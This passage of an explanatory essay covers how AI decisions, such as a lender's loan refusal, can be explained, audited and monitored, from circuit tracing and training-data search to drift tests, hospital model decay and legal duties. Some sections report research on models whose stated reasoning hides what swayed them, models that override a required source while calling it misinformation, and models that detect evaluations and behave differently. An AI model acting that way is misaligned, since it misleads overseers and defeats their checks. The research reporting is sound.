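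The substitute is also an imperfect copy. On a small research model, the best version chose the same next token as the original for 50% of the test prompts, which excluded the easiest ones. For Haiku, the features failed to reproduce about 22% of the neurons' output by the paper's measure. Adding error terms makes the final output match exactly, but does not guarantee that the original reached it in the same way. The graph's estimates of one feature's influence on another correlated at 0.72 with the measured effects of removing the first feature. Predictions became much less accurate over many layers.

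Lindsey and colleagues found the graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successes. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that it chose B because a feature marking the correct option was active there. The graph did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that depended on attention, which the method holds fixed. The same problem could easily arise if the lender's prompt ends with a choice between "approve" and "refuse". The method worked worst on an unusual input, the kind most likely to need an explanation. Somebody had disguised a request for malicious software with odd spelling, and nearly all the nodes for the disguised text were error terms, so the researchers could not trace the refusal back to its origin.

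Later work has done more to extend the method than to remove these limits. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made it available for open-weight models. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) tries to reduce the manual work of grouping and labelling features. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the method to a model that also reads images, but human experts still work out the final circuit. *DifFRACT* (2026) adapts it to an image generator, again with a separate graph for each prompt.

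Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) turns a model's internal numbers into ordinary text. Anthropic says it did this because its earlier tools "don't speak for themselves". Text is easier to read than a graph with hundreds of nodes, but a fluent description can also be wrong and needs the same kind of test. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) evaluates explanations of a model's behaviour by changing the prompt and checking what happens. Interpretability tools did not improve results in its evaluation, whether or not the model reasoned before answering.

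### Searching the training data

A model's weights come from its training data, so another way to explain an output is to look for the examples that produced it. The most direct test is to remove an example, train the model again and see what changes. Suppose the lender estimates an applicant's risk from ten similar past borrowers, three of whom defaulted, which gives an estimate of 30%. Removing one of the defaulters would lower it to two out of nine, or 22%.

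Retraining a large model for every example is out of the question. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining:

change in output if example z is removed ≈ (1/n) × ∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

n is the number of examples, ∇L(z) is the direction in which the error on z changes fastest as the parameters change, and ∇f is the corresponding direction for the output. H describes how sharply the average error curves around its minimum. In the lender's case, the formula gives (0.3 − 1)/10, a fall of 7 percentage points to 23%, close to the exact answer.

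The method is difficult to apply to large models because H has one row and one column for every parameter. For a model with 32 billion parameters, H would have about 10²¹ entries. Some techniques avoid writing H out, but they still require comparing the output with every training example. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes influence functions as intractable for training data of trillions of tokens.

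Liu and colleagues search for matching text instead. Their system takes an answer from OLMo, a family of language models whose training data are public, and finds passages that also appear word for word in those data. For the largest OLMo model this means searching 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens. The search is fast because the system has already sorted every point in the data at which a passage could begin, in the order of the text that follows it. A training set that consisted only of "the bank refused the loan" would produce this list:

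- bank refused the loan
- loan
- refused the loan
- the bank refused the loan
- the loan

To look up "the loan was late", a computer finds where the phrase would go in the list, which is just after "the loan". Each comparison halves the remaining list, so searching even 4.6 trillion entries takes only about 42 comparisons. The longest match must be with one of the entries on either side of that position.

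The system then keeps the longest and most unusual matches, about 23 for an answer of 458 tokens, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. In a test on 98 conversations, this took 4.46 seconds on average. In one example, OLMo's output included the statement that Seattle's Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, and the system found the same words in OLMo's training data, with links to the original web pages. In another, a line of arithmetic from a competition problem appeared word for word in the data from the last stage of training.

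Liu and colleagues warn against reading these documents as causes of the output. The search does not use the model, so it would have returned the same documents if a person had typed the sentence about the Space Needle. Removing all of them might not change the output, because the model could have learned the date from thousands of pages that word it differently. A document can also shape an answer without sharing a phrase with it.

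Small edits can also hide a real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on copied code with renamed variables. Each new name breaks a match, which splits a long passage into short fragments that many documents share. On passages of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points lower than a rival method on a 100-point measure of how high the true source ranked.

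A lender with a small model can do better than either method. If it suspects that loans from the 2008 financial crisis raised the woman's estimated risk, it can refit January's formula without them and see whether her estimate stays above 30%. This is a causal test, but it shows the effect of the whole group of loans, not of any one borrower's loan.

### Reading the model's stated reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. They produce this text the same way they produce any other text, and it can leave out what drove the answer, even though it looks like the trace with reasons that MYCIN lacked.

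To test whether a model's stated reasoning reveals what influenced its answer, researchers usually ask a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a particular option, such as a remark that a professor favours it. If the model switches to that option, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, summarises an earlier test of this kind by Yanda Chen and colleagues. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) gives a figure of less than 20% for the same research, which is a reason to be wary of any single number.

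Young tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, about 29% of the hinted runs. Models mentioned the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of those cases, depending on the model. They were least likely to mention a hint that appealed to consistency (35.5%), followed by one that gave the user's opinion (53.9%). The type of training predicted how often a model mentioned the hints better than the model's size did.

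The percentages also depend on the classification method. Young had previously applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints that gave the user's opinion, two of the methods agreed barely more often than chance.

Using a keyword search, Young found that about 87.5% of the models' reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, but only about 28.6% of their final answers did. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler possibility is that final answers are shorter and leave most things out. Either way, a lender that saved only the final answer would lose most of the evidence that a hint had mattered.

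*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint that influenced it, and that a model may mention a hint that had no influence. For example, a hint might lead a model to consider option C, and the model might then find a sound argument for C and answer on that basis. That argument is part of the real cause of the answer, but the hint is too. Conversely, a model may write out a hint only to compare it with an answer it has already reached. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) finds that models trained to reason mention hints that influenced them significantly more often than other models do.

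The problem also appears outside artificial tests with planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* describes earlier work in which a model answers yes both to whether X is greater than Y and to whether Y is greater than X, and supports each answer with reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence of "performative" reasoning, in which a model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer. It also cites findings that reasoning tends to be more faithful when a model needs it to get the answer right. A large model could probably decide a simple loan application without writing out any reasoning, so the reasoning it does write may be less faithful.

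Models can also depart from their instructions in different ways. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined cases in which models did not follow a source document that their task required them to follow. In 65.1% of its reasoning texts, a Claude Sonnet model argued that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. GPT-4o most often failed by discussing the document's structure without mentioning that it was overriding the contents. The paper considers Claude's pattern more dangerous because the reasoning looks responsible to anyone who has not seen the original instruction. An investigator who has the instruction might still prefer Claude's pattern, because the text reveals the disagreement, whereas GPT-4o's text offers nothing to follow up.

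Checking whether answers are correct does not solve this. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between unfaithful reasoning and wrong answers. It also found that the step leading to the final answer was less faithful when the model was less certain, with correlations from 0.33 to 0.80 across models and datasets. If the same holds for loans, the stated reasons would be least reliable for borderline applicants like the woman, who have the most cause to ask for them.

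Developers can train models to give more faithful reasons, but they need a way to measure faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these measures are proxies and that an improvement on one may not carry over to another. For example, a model that learns to mention planted hints could still fail to mention that an applicant's postcode influenced its decision.

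### Past decisions and real audits

Suppose a language model had read the woman's application in January and recommended a refusal. In October, each method would require different evidence.

| Method | What the lender would need | What it could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit tracing | The exact text sent, the weights, and features trained for that version of the model | Possible intermediate steps, which it could test by changing features |
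| Influence functions | The weights, the training data and a great deal of computing power | An estimate of which examples mattered |
| Text matching | The saved answer and an index of the training data | Where similar wording occurs |
| Stated reasoning | The reasoning text saved in January | Reasons the model gave, which may leave out the main one |

All of these can apply to one past decision, but the lender could carry out the first three only with an unusually open model. Asking the current model to explain the refusal would only produce new text, perhaps from a different model than the one that refused her.

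The hint tests, by contrast, measure a model's overall behavior. Even if a model mentions 89.9% of the hints that sway it, the tests don't show whether the woman's case was among the other 10.1%. To find out, the lender would have to run her application again with the suspected influence removed. Circuit tracing can explain a single decision, but that explanation may not apply to the next one. Ameisen and colleagues found it hard to understand how features interact across all prompts, except in narrow areas such as adding small numbers.

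*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes how Anthropic used interpretability to study whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could recognise that it was being tested, as part of the company's checks for misaligned behaviour. Anthropic was examining its own model and had full access to the weights. An outside auditor asking why a bank refused somebody a loan would not have that access, and would be asking about a single decision rather than the model as a whole.

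An earlier audit shows what can go wrong when auditors cannot see inside a system. The news organisation ProPublica investigated COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict reoffending. ProPublica could not see the formula, so it built a simple model of the scores, found that race was a factor in that model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects that ProPublica's model may have relied on different inputs from COMPAS. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model that uses race can imitate one that does not. This criticism concerns how COMPAS calculated its scores and does not settle whether they treated Black defendants fairly.

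### Models that are readable from the start

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, concludes that organisations should not rely on explanations of opaque models for high-stakes decisions. They should use models that people can read. The argument has five premises:

1. When the inputs are structured and meaningful, such as age or number of missed payments, readable models are usually about as accurate as opaque ones.
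2. A separate explanation of an opaque model cannot be completely faithful. If it were, it could replace the model.
3. Even an accurate explanation may leave out too much. A map of where an image classifier "looked" can be almost the same for "husky" as for "flute".
4. People cannot easily combine an opaque score with facts it ignores. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this.
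5. Complicated systems invite mistakes. COMPAS requires more than 130 answers about each person.

The fifth premise is easy to check. If staff have a 1% chance of making an error each time they enter one of 130 answers, the probability of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or 73%.

The second claim is too strong if it covers every explanation. It applies to a simple model meant to imitate a complicated one everywhere. A counterfactual explanation is much narrower, and the lender can verify it by running the model. The statement that a debt ratio of 0.57 would have been enough for the woman was exactly true in January, however the model worked. Rudin answers that such statements are not sufficient for high-stakes decisions, partly because the smallest change may not be the easiest one for a particular person.

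Most of the weight therefore rests on the first premise. Rudin's main example is a model that predicts whether a released defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for:

- men aged 18 to 20;
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences;
- anyone with more than three previous offences.

Everyone else gets a prediction of no arrest. On data from Broward County, Florida, this list was about as accurate as COMPAS. An algorithm found it by searching for the list with the lowest value of

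share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ at 0.01, an extra rule must correct at least 1% of cases to be kept. A reader can trace the result as easily as one of MYCIN's conclusions, but no specialist wrote the rules, and nobody can say why the age limit is 20 instead of 21.

Rudin notes that experts designed COMPAS by hand and that it would probably be readable if its owner published it. It is opaque because it is secret, so matching it does not prove that a short list can match a large neural network.

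The usual reply is that readable models are less accurate, and recent evidence supports this more strongly than the evidence available in 2018 did. *TabArena* (2025) compares models on 51 tables of real data and gives each model an Elo rating, as in chess. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), a lead of 400 points means that one model should beat another ten times out of eleven. *TabArena* also reports each model's "improvability", which is the percentage by which the best model's error is lower than that model's, averaged over the tables.

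The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is one of the readable entries. It is the kind of model with one graph per input that Caruana and colleagues used on pneumonia patients. In June 2025 a tuned EBM scored 1,236 and the leading model scored 1,569, so the leader should have won about 87% of their contests. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the rankings from late 2026, when the leader's expected win rate against the EBM had risen to almost 99%. As an illustration, the last column below shows the AUC each model would have on a dataset where the best possible entry reached 0.90, if the model's improvability there equalled its average.

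| Model | Readable? | Elo | Improvability | Illustrative AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | No | 1,957 | 4.4% | 0.895 |
| LightGBM, tuned | No | 1,368 | 17.7% | 0.878 |
| EBM, tuned | Yes | 1,220 | 21.2% | 0.873 |
| Linear model, tuned | Yes | 949 | 34.6% | 0.847 |

LightGBM combines many decision trees and is typical of the models companies have used for years. The EBM is only slightly behind it, so Rudin's premise holds up fairly well in that comparison. The EBM is further behind tabular foundation models such as Kumo-Tabular, which are neural networks that developers train in advance on many tables. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) found some recognisable structure inside one of these models, but says that understanding of how they reach their predictions is still very limited.

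A lender might not gain the full difference, because the averages cover very different datasets. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) explains that readable additive models lose most where the answer depends on combinations of many inputs. They remain competitive on small tables. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found that the choice of method also matters. EBMs were among the best at predicting quantities.

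A ranking on fixed datasets also leaves out what people do after reading a model. When Rudin worked on predicting electrical failures in New York, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models exposed errors in the data, and correcting them improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did. The doctors who spotted the asthma rule also found a problem by reading a model. Drift can also reverse a ranking, as Lee and colleagues found with models of pupils' answers.

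Rudin proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy an opaque model if a readable one performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations to report how accurate a readable model would be. By late 2026, the stronger rule would allow many opaque models because they perform slightly better. The weaker rule seems more useful, since it would make a lender state how much accuracy it gains by giving up a formula its staff can follow.

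Tabular foundation models also complicate the records because they take a lender's past loans as part of the input and predict from them without retraining. Adding last month's loans can therefore change an applicant's predicted risk while the model's weights stay the same. To repeat January's refusal, the lender would need the exact loans it supplied that day. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) tries to explain a prediction by the past cases behind it. A loan officer could then tell the woman which earlier borrowers counted most against her, and she could argue that she was not like them.

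Readable models have limits too. The VA's CAN score is a published formula, but its decline was still hard to explain. A short list of rules also cannot interpret a letter, such as one from the nurse about her unpaid leave. A lender could use a language model to extract the dates and her usual salary from the letter, then use a readable formula to make the decision. The lender could not trace how the language model extracted those details, but an employee could check them against the letter in a minute, and every later step would be arithmetic.

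## Monitoring: finding out that behaviour has changed

A lender can understand every step of its formula and still not know from it whether customers repay as they used to. To find out, the lender has to monitor the system, which means continuing to measure it after deployment. Some measurements are available immediately but show little about accuracy, and those that do show it can take a year or more.

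| What the lender watches | Examples | When it knows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Applicants' debt ratios and missed payments | When they apply | A change in how people with the same file repay |
| Outputs | Average risk, share of applications refused | The same day | A change in how people with the same file repay |
| Operating signals | Missing credit reports, slow responses, how often staff overrule the formula | The same day | A change in the world that leaves the data supply intact |
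| Outcomes | Repayments and defaults | Months or years later | Whether refused applicants would have repaid |

The outputs of a fixed formula can change only if its inputs do, but monitoring the outputs is still useful because it shows which input changes matter. A model with a hundred inputs may hardly use some of them, so a large shift in one of those will barely change the risk estimates.

In the earlier example of rising interest rates, the woman's application looks the same and every data feed works normally. The lender will find out about the change only when people like her default.

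### The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test

A drift detector is software that compares recent data with older data and raises an alarm if they differ. Many detectors use the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares one variable in two samples. Here is how it works with ten debt ratios:

1. Take the two samples. Five applicants in January had ratios of 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.60. Five in October had ratios of 0.25, 0.50, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90.
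2. At each value, calculate the share of each sample that is at or below it. These running shares are the sample's cumulative distribution. At 0.40, the share is four-fifths for January and one-fifth for October.
3. Find the largest gap between the two shares, called D. Here D is 0.6, at a ratio of 0.40.
4. Work out how often chance would produce a gap that large. There are 252 ways to divide these ten ratios into two groups of five, and 90 of them give a gap of at least 0.6.

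Chance would therefore produce such a gap 36% of the time. October's applicants look more indebted, but ten people are too few to be sure. By convention, analysts call a result significant if chance would produce it less than 5% of the time. For large samples of n and m records, the gap needed at this level is about

D = 1.36 × √(1/n + 1/m)

Ozechi's fraud data had 354,324 training records and 59,054 in each later window. With samples that large, even a gap of 0.006 is statistically significant.

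Suppose the lender had this many records, ran the test on its risk estimates and got a D of 0.006. Because D is the largest gap anywhere on the scale, including at the 30% cut-off, the share of applicants the formula refuses would have moved by at most 0.6 percentage points, for example from 20% to 20.6%. The shift would probably be real, but the lender would have little reason to act on it.

Small samples can instead hide large changes. With 200 applications from each period, the gap has to reach about 0.136, so the refusal rate could rise from 20% to 33% without an alarm. A test of the refusal rate alone would catch that rise, but the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test covers the whole distribution, which makes it less sensitive to any particular difference. The lender would do better to decide beforehand how large a change would matter, such as two percentage points in the refusal rate, and collect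 enough applications to detect it.

Testing many inputs also adds false alarms. At the 5% level, a hundred unchanged inputs will set off about five alarms every time the lender runs the tests. Because the test examines one input at a time, it can also miss changes in how inputs combine. If heavy debts and missed payments used to occur in the same people and now occur in different people, each input may still have the same distribution as before.

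Even a large shift may have nothing to do with a decline in performance, as with the inputs to the VA's CAN score.

### Waiting for outcomes

Suppose the lender makes 1,000 loans a month and the formula predicts that 10% of them will default. From January the true rate is 12%, and it takes a year to find out whether a loan has defaulted. January's loans should produce about 100 defaults but produce about 120. Chance alone would give 120 or more in roughly one month out of 50, so this is fairly good evidence of a problem, but the lender does not have it until the following January. By then it has made 12,000 loans at the higher rate and can expect about 240 more defaults than it planned for.

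The lender could watch for an earlier sign, such as a missed first instalment, which it would know about within weeks. It would then be relying on this sign to predict default, and the relationship between the two can change too.

Incomplete outcome data can also mislead. Suppose 120 of 1,000 hospital patients will have a complication within 30 days of a scan. By day 15 the hospital may know of 80 complications, but it cannot yet rule one out for any of the other 920 patients. If it counts only settled cases, the complication rate is 100%. If it treats the other 920 as healthy, the rate is 8% instead of 12%. The hospital has to wait until day 30 or estimate the final rate from the share of complications that usually appear by day 15.

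### Four hospital systems over two years

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems that a large healthcare organisation was using in routine care. The systems made about 1.8 million predictions over 18 to 24 months, and nobody changed the models, their inputs or their cut-offs in that period. The table gives each figure before launch, in the first six months of use, and after that.

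| System | What it predicts | AUROC | Calibration slope | Usual wait for the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Transfer to intensive care within 24 hours | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 | 1 to 3 days |
| B | Sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 | 3 to 14 days |
| C | A diagnosis in specialist clinics | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 | 2 to 8 weeks |
| D | A bad outcome within 30 days, from scans | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 | 7 to 30 days |

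AUROC measures how well a system ranks patients. The calibration slope measures whether its predicted risks are too extreme. Analysts usually get it by fitting a line to the outcomes:

actual log-odds = intercept + slope × predicted log-odds

A well-calibrated model has a calibration intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. After six months, System A had an intercept of −0.36 and a slope of 0.71. If the two were fitted together (some analysts calculate the intercept separately), patients with a predicted risk of 50% had a real risk of about 41%, and those with a predicted risk of 5% had a real risk of about 8%. The ward team reviews patients whose scores pass a fixed cut-off, so errors like these can make its list too long or too short.

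A hospital needs to watch both slope and AUROC. In the first six months, System A's slope fell by 0.13 while its AUROC fell by only 0.01, a drop that could be chance. A hospital that watched only AUROC would have noticed the decline much later. System B followed the same pattern, but System D's AUROC fell by 0.07 overall, the most of the four systems, while its slope in the first six months was compatible with no change.

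Kopanitsa also looked at what else changed as calibration got worse. On a standardised scale where zero means no association, the coefficients for missing inputs ranged from −0.21 in System D to −0.42 in System A. In Systems A and B, the missing inputs were mainly recent vital signs, laboratory results that were still pending when the model ran, and notes that depended on staff finishing other work. Late data was clearly associated with worse calibration in every system except C. The coefficients for patients' demographics were between −0.03 and −0.06, too small to distinguish from zero. The frequency of the outcome had a modest association in Systems A and B.

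The lender could have a similar problem. Suppose the credit bureau's reports start arriving late, and the software enters zero missed payments whenever a report is missing. The woman's risk then comes out at 14% instead of 31%, and the lender approves her. An attribution would correctly show that missed payments added nothing to her score, because the formula never received hers. To explain the approval, the lender would need a record that the report was missing.

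Kopanitsa recommends using operating signals like these for early warning and outcomes for confirmation. The signals are available when the model runs, before any treatment that follows an alert can affect them.

The study gives stronger evidence that the systems got worse than that operating signals would have given useful warning. All the data come from one organisation, and the systems are anonymous, so outsiders cannot check the results against other information about them. Excluding systems that staff had retrained kept the comparison clean, but the results therefore describe only models that nobody maintained. The links between the signals and the decline are also only associations. Missing data and poor calibration both increased gradually, and two steady trends will correlate even if neither affects the other. The main combined analysis adjusted for time, which reduces this problem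 but does not remove it.

It is also unclear how early a warning would come, because the signals changed before or alongside the decline, and a signal that changes alongside it gives no advance notice. The study did not test an alarm, count false alarms or examine what happened when staff responded. A hospital that monitored only its data supply would probably also miss a decline like the CAN score's, which came mainly from the outcome becoming rarer.

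### When there is no single right answer

A lender can check a prediction of default against whether the borrower repays, but it has no equivalent test for refusal letters written by a language model. One letter to the woman might begin with her debt ratio and another with her missed payment, and both could be accurate. A program that compared the wording would report a large change between them, but it would report little change if a letter kept the usual wording and gave the wrong debt ratio.

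Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, collected difficulties of this kind for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which published the work as NIST AI 800-4. They held three workshops with experts from government, industry, universities and civil society in April and May 2025, and reviewed 87 papers. They then sorted monitoring into six categories, which for the lender's letters might cover the following:

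- functionality, such as whether the letters still give the right figures;
- operations, such as whether the service is available and responds on time;
- human factors, such as whether applicants understand the letters;
- security, such as whether applicants can manipulate the model through what they write on the form;
- compliance, such as whether the letters meet legal requirements;
- large-scale impacts, such as whether the system is shutting a whole district out of credit.

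The barriers to monitoring functionality included the difficulty of detecting drift and a lack of ground truth, or reliable correct answers to compare outputs with. One participant asked how to detect "when a model becomes stale". The barrier to monitoring operations was fragmented logging across systems that run in many places. For example, if 3% of the lender's requests to the credit bureau began to fail, the network team's log would record the errors, and the language model's log would contain letters that no longer mentioned missed payments. Neither team would know what had happened unless someone compared the logs.

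The work catalogues what practitioners and researchers find hard. It does not test methods or measure how common each problem is, and its literature review ended in June 2025, so some tools may have improved since then. It is still useful because it shows that many basic questions remain open, including how often to monitor, who should do it and what to do after an alarm.

A common substitute for ground truth is a judge, a second language model that grades the first one's output. Suppose 2% of the lender's letters contain a serious mistake, and the judge flags 90% of the bad letters and 5% of the good ones. It then flags 6.7% of all letters:

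0.02 × 90% + 0.98 × 5% = 6.7%

If the share of bad letters doubles to 4%, the judge flags 8.4% of all letters, only a quarter more than before. If the judge's provider instead updates it so that it flags 7% of good letters, it will flag 8.7% of all letters even though the letters haven't changed.

The lender can guard against this by having people check a random sample of letters, including ones the judge passed. This gives an estimate of the judge's error rates, from which the lender can calculate the true share of bad letters:

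share of bad letters = (share flagged − 5%) / (90% − 5%)

With 8.4% flagged, this gives the correct 4%. The lender would have to repeat the check after every change to the judge or the letter-writing model.

A program can check the parts of a letter that have right answers, such as whether the debt ratio matches the application and whether the cited lending policy exists. The lender could also run the same test files every week, but Rao and colleagues note that some models can detect when they are being evaluated and may behave differently in real use, so the lender would need to check real letters too. Surveys are a weak guide, since one workshop participant expected most people to answer them only if they were unhappy.

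### Review that thins out

People can also review a system's work directly, but this is expensive, so organisations often plan to do less of it over time. In October 2026 Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes creams and other topical acne treatments to adults. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient gets it. In the second stage, the system issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them daily afterwards. This stage covers roughly the next 500 patients, according to Nolla's chief medical adviser, quoted in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, so about 600 patients get individual review. In the third stage, physicians review only a weekly sample.

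What each stage could detect depends on how common an error is. The table gives the chance that reviewers see at least one example, assuming that each patient has one prescription, reviewers recognise every error, and the weekly sample is 20.

| Stage | Error affecting 1 patient in 100 | Error affecting 1 patient in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | 63% | 10% |
| Next 500 patients | 99% | 39% |
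| Sample of 20 a week | 18% each week | 2% each week |

With a 2% chance each week of seeing the rarer error, reviewers would wait about 50 weeks on average for their first example, nearly as long as the whole pilot. Only the first stage can stop a bad prescription before it reaches the patient.

The closest review also comes at the start, when drift has had the least time to develop. If new phone cameras alter patients' photographs next spring, the weekly sample may be the only remaining review that could reveal the change. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in earlier cases. If agreement fell from 96% to 90%, a sample of 20 would contain two disagreements on average. But about one week in five would have two or more disagreements even if agreement stayed at 96%. Physicians would therefore have to combine several weeks of reviews before they could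 be confident that agreement had fallen.

Physicians' agreement with the system also doesn't guarantee a good outcome. A physician who looks at the same photographs may make the same mistake, and it takes time to see whether a treatment works. Nolla checks in with patients weekly and refers those who are not getting results to a clinician. The share of patients it refers could be a better warning of problems than how often physicians agree with the system.

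The director of Utah's AI office told KSL that Nolla's monthly reports would cover things like the number of patients and any outcomes observed. The state set out more detailed requirements for an earlier pilot, in which an AI system from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires monthly figures for how often physicians agree with the system, with separate rates for the requests it accepts and those it denies. The rate for denials matters because a patient whom the system wrongly turns away may go elsewhere, leaving no sign of an error. Doctronic must also submit random examples of successes and failures, and report any complaints and harm to patients that it learns of.

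Doctronic's review periods are longer too. According to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians check the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Reviewing 1,000 cases instead of 500 raises the chance of finding an error that occurs once in 1,000 cases from 39% to 63%. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) confirms that a physician was still approving every renewal in April.

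Reduced review is easier to defend for mild acne than for most of medicine, because Nolla's system can choose only from treatments approved in advance and the pilot excludes severe cases and oral drugs. In riskier settings, a regulator could require a temporary return to full review after every software update or significant change in the inputs.

### Responses, and what they do to explanations

When monitoring reveals a problem, the lender first has to find out where it is. If re-running stored applications shows that the system has not changed, the lender can respond in several ways, each of which affects how it can explain decisions later.

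| Response | What the lender needs | Effect on later explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the data supply | The source of the missing or late data | The model's reasons stay the same, but the lender has to mark decisions that used faulty data |
| Recalibrate | Enough recent outcomes to estimate one or two numbers | The inputs keep their relative importance, but advice to applicants may expire |
| Retrain | Many recent outcomes | Reasons and advice can both change, so the lender needs the old model as well as the new one |
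| Restrict | A rule for which cases the system may still decide | Some decisions now depend on a person's reasons |
| Withdraw | Another way to make the decisions | Past decisions still need the old model |

Recalibration changes the least. In the earlier recession example, the lender would raise the formula's constant from −3 to −2.19. The woman's attribution would stay the same because the weights on her inputs would not change. Her counterfactual would change, however, and she would need a debt ratio of 0.17 instead of 0.57 to get under the 30% cut-off.

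The lender could instead keep the formula and lower the cut-off from 30% to 16%. This would refuse the same people, but the woman's record would still give her risk as 31% when it was really 50%. That would mislead anyone who read the record later, unless the lender had also noted why it moved the cut-off.

If higher interest rates have made debts harder to repay, neither of these changes would be enough, because the model's weight on the debt ratio would be wrong. Retraining can correct the weight, but only with enough loan outcomes from after the rates rose, and outcomes are the slowest data to arrive. A lender in a hurry might retrain on a few months of loans and get weights that mostly reflect chance.

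In the meantime, the lender could use the formula only where it still works. If late credit reports are the problem, for example, the formula could decide only the applications whose reports have arrived, and a loan officer could decide the rest. The lender would then have to record whether the formula or an officer decided each application, along with the officer's reasons. Without that record, it could again be unable to explain why two people with the same debts and missed payments got different answers.

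Withdrawing a model makes sense when its errors are serious and no repair is ready. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026) cites a sepsis model that staff temporarily switched off and whose alerts increased by 43% during the COVID-19 pandemic. The same review of prediction models in hospitals found few papers that described ongoing monitoring, and Kopanitsa notes that few studies record how organisations respond to a decline or whether the response works.

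The lender has to keep a copy of the withdrawn model and a record of the dates when staff switched it off. Without those dates, an investigator might run an application from March through the old model and get a convincing explanation for a decision that a loan officer had made without it.

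## What the law requires to be explained and kept

Whether the woman gets an answer in October depends on the law as well as on what the lender chose to save. The law may require the lender to give her a reason, keep a record of the decision, or continue checking the system that made it. A lender can meet one of these duties and fail another, for example by sending every applicant an accurate reason and then deleting the formula.

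### What an auditor needs besides a log

A log alone does not make a system auditable (open to checking by an authorised outsider). Suppose an auditor visits the lender in October and receives a complete log, which shows the woman's risk as 31% and the result as a refusal. To check the 31%, the auditor also needs the formula used in January. ProPublica did not have the COMPAS formula and had to guess at it from the scores.

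The auditor then needs a standard from outside the lender, and that standard can change. The 30% cut-off is enough to show that the refusal followed the lender's policy, but not that the policy was lawful. Steptoe's *CFPB finalizes rule narrowing fair lending regulations* describes an April 2026 rule from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). The rule ends liability under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act for disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral policy puts a protected group at a disadvantage. An auditor could calculate the same gap in refusal rates before and after the change, but the gap alone would no longer show a breach of that Act.

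Independence matters because whoever chooses the files to examine can affect whether defects are found. If 2% of the lender's refusals have a defect, a random sample of 100 has an 87% chance of including at least one, but a sample of 100 picked by the lender may include none.

### Reasons, records and continued checks

The table compares the main duties in the European Union, the United States and Canada.

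| Rule | What it demands | Who must comply | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | A reason, on request | Whoever controls the personal data | In force |
| EU AI Act, logging | A record, for at least six months | Provider and deployer | Applies to credit from 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, post-market monitoring | Continued checks | Provider | No practical effect on credit until the same date |
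| EU AI Act, right to an explanation | A reason, on request | Deployer | No practical effect on credit until the same date |
| US Regulation B | A reason, and a record for 25 months | Lender | In force |
| US change plans for medical AI | Checks on planned updates | Manufacturer | In force, but optional |
| Canada's Guideline E-23 | Records and continued checks | Federally regulated financial institutions | Takes effect on 1 May 2027 |

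### A phone contract for ten euros a month

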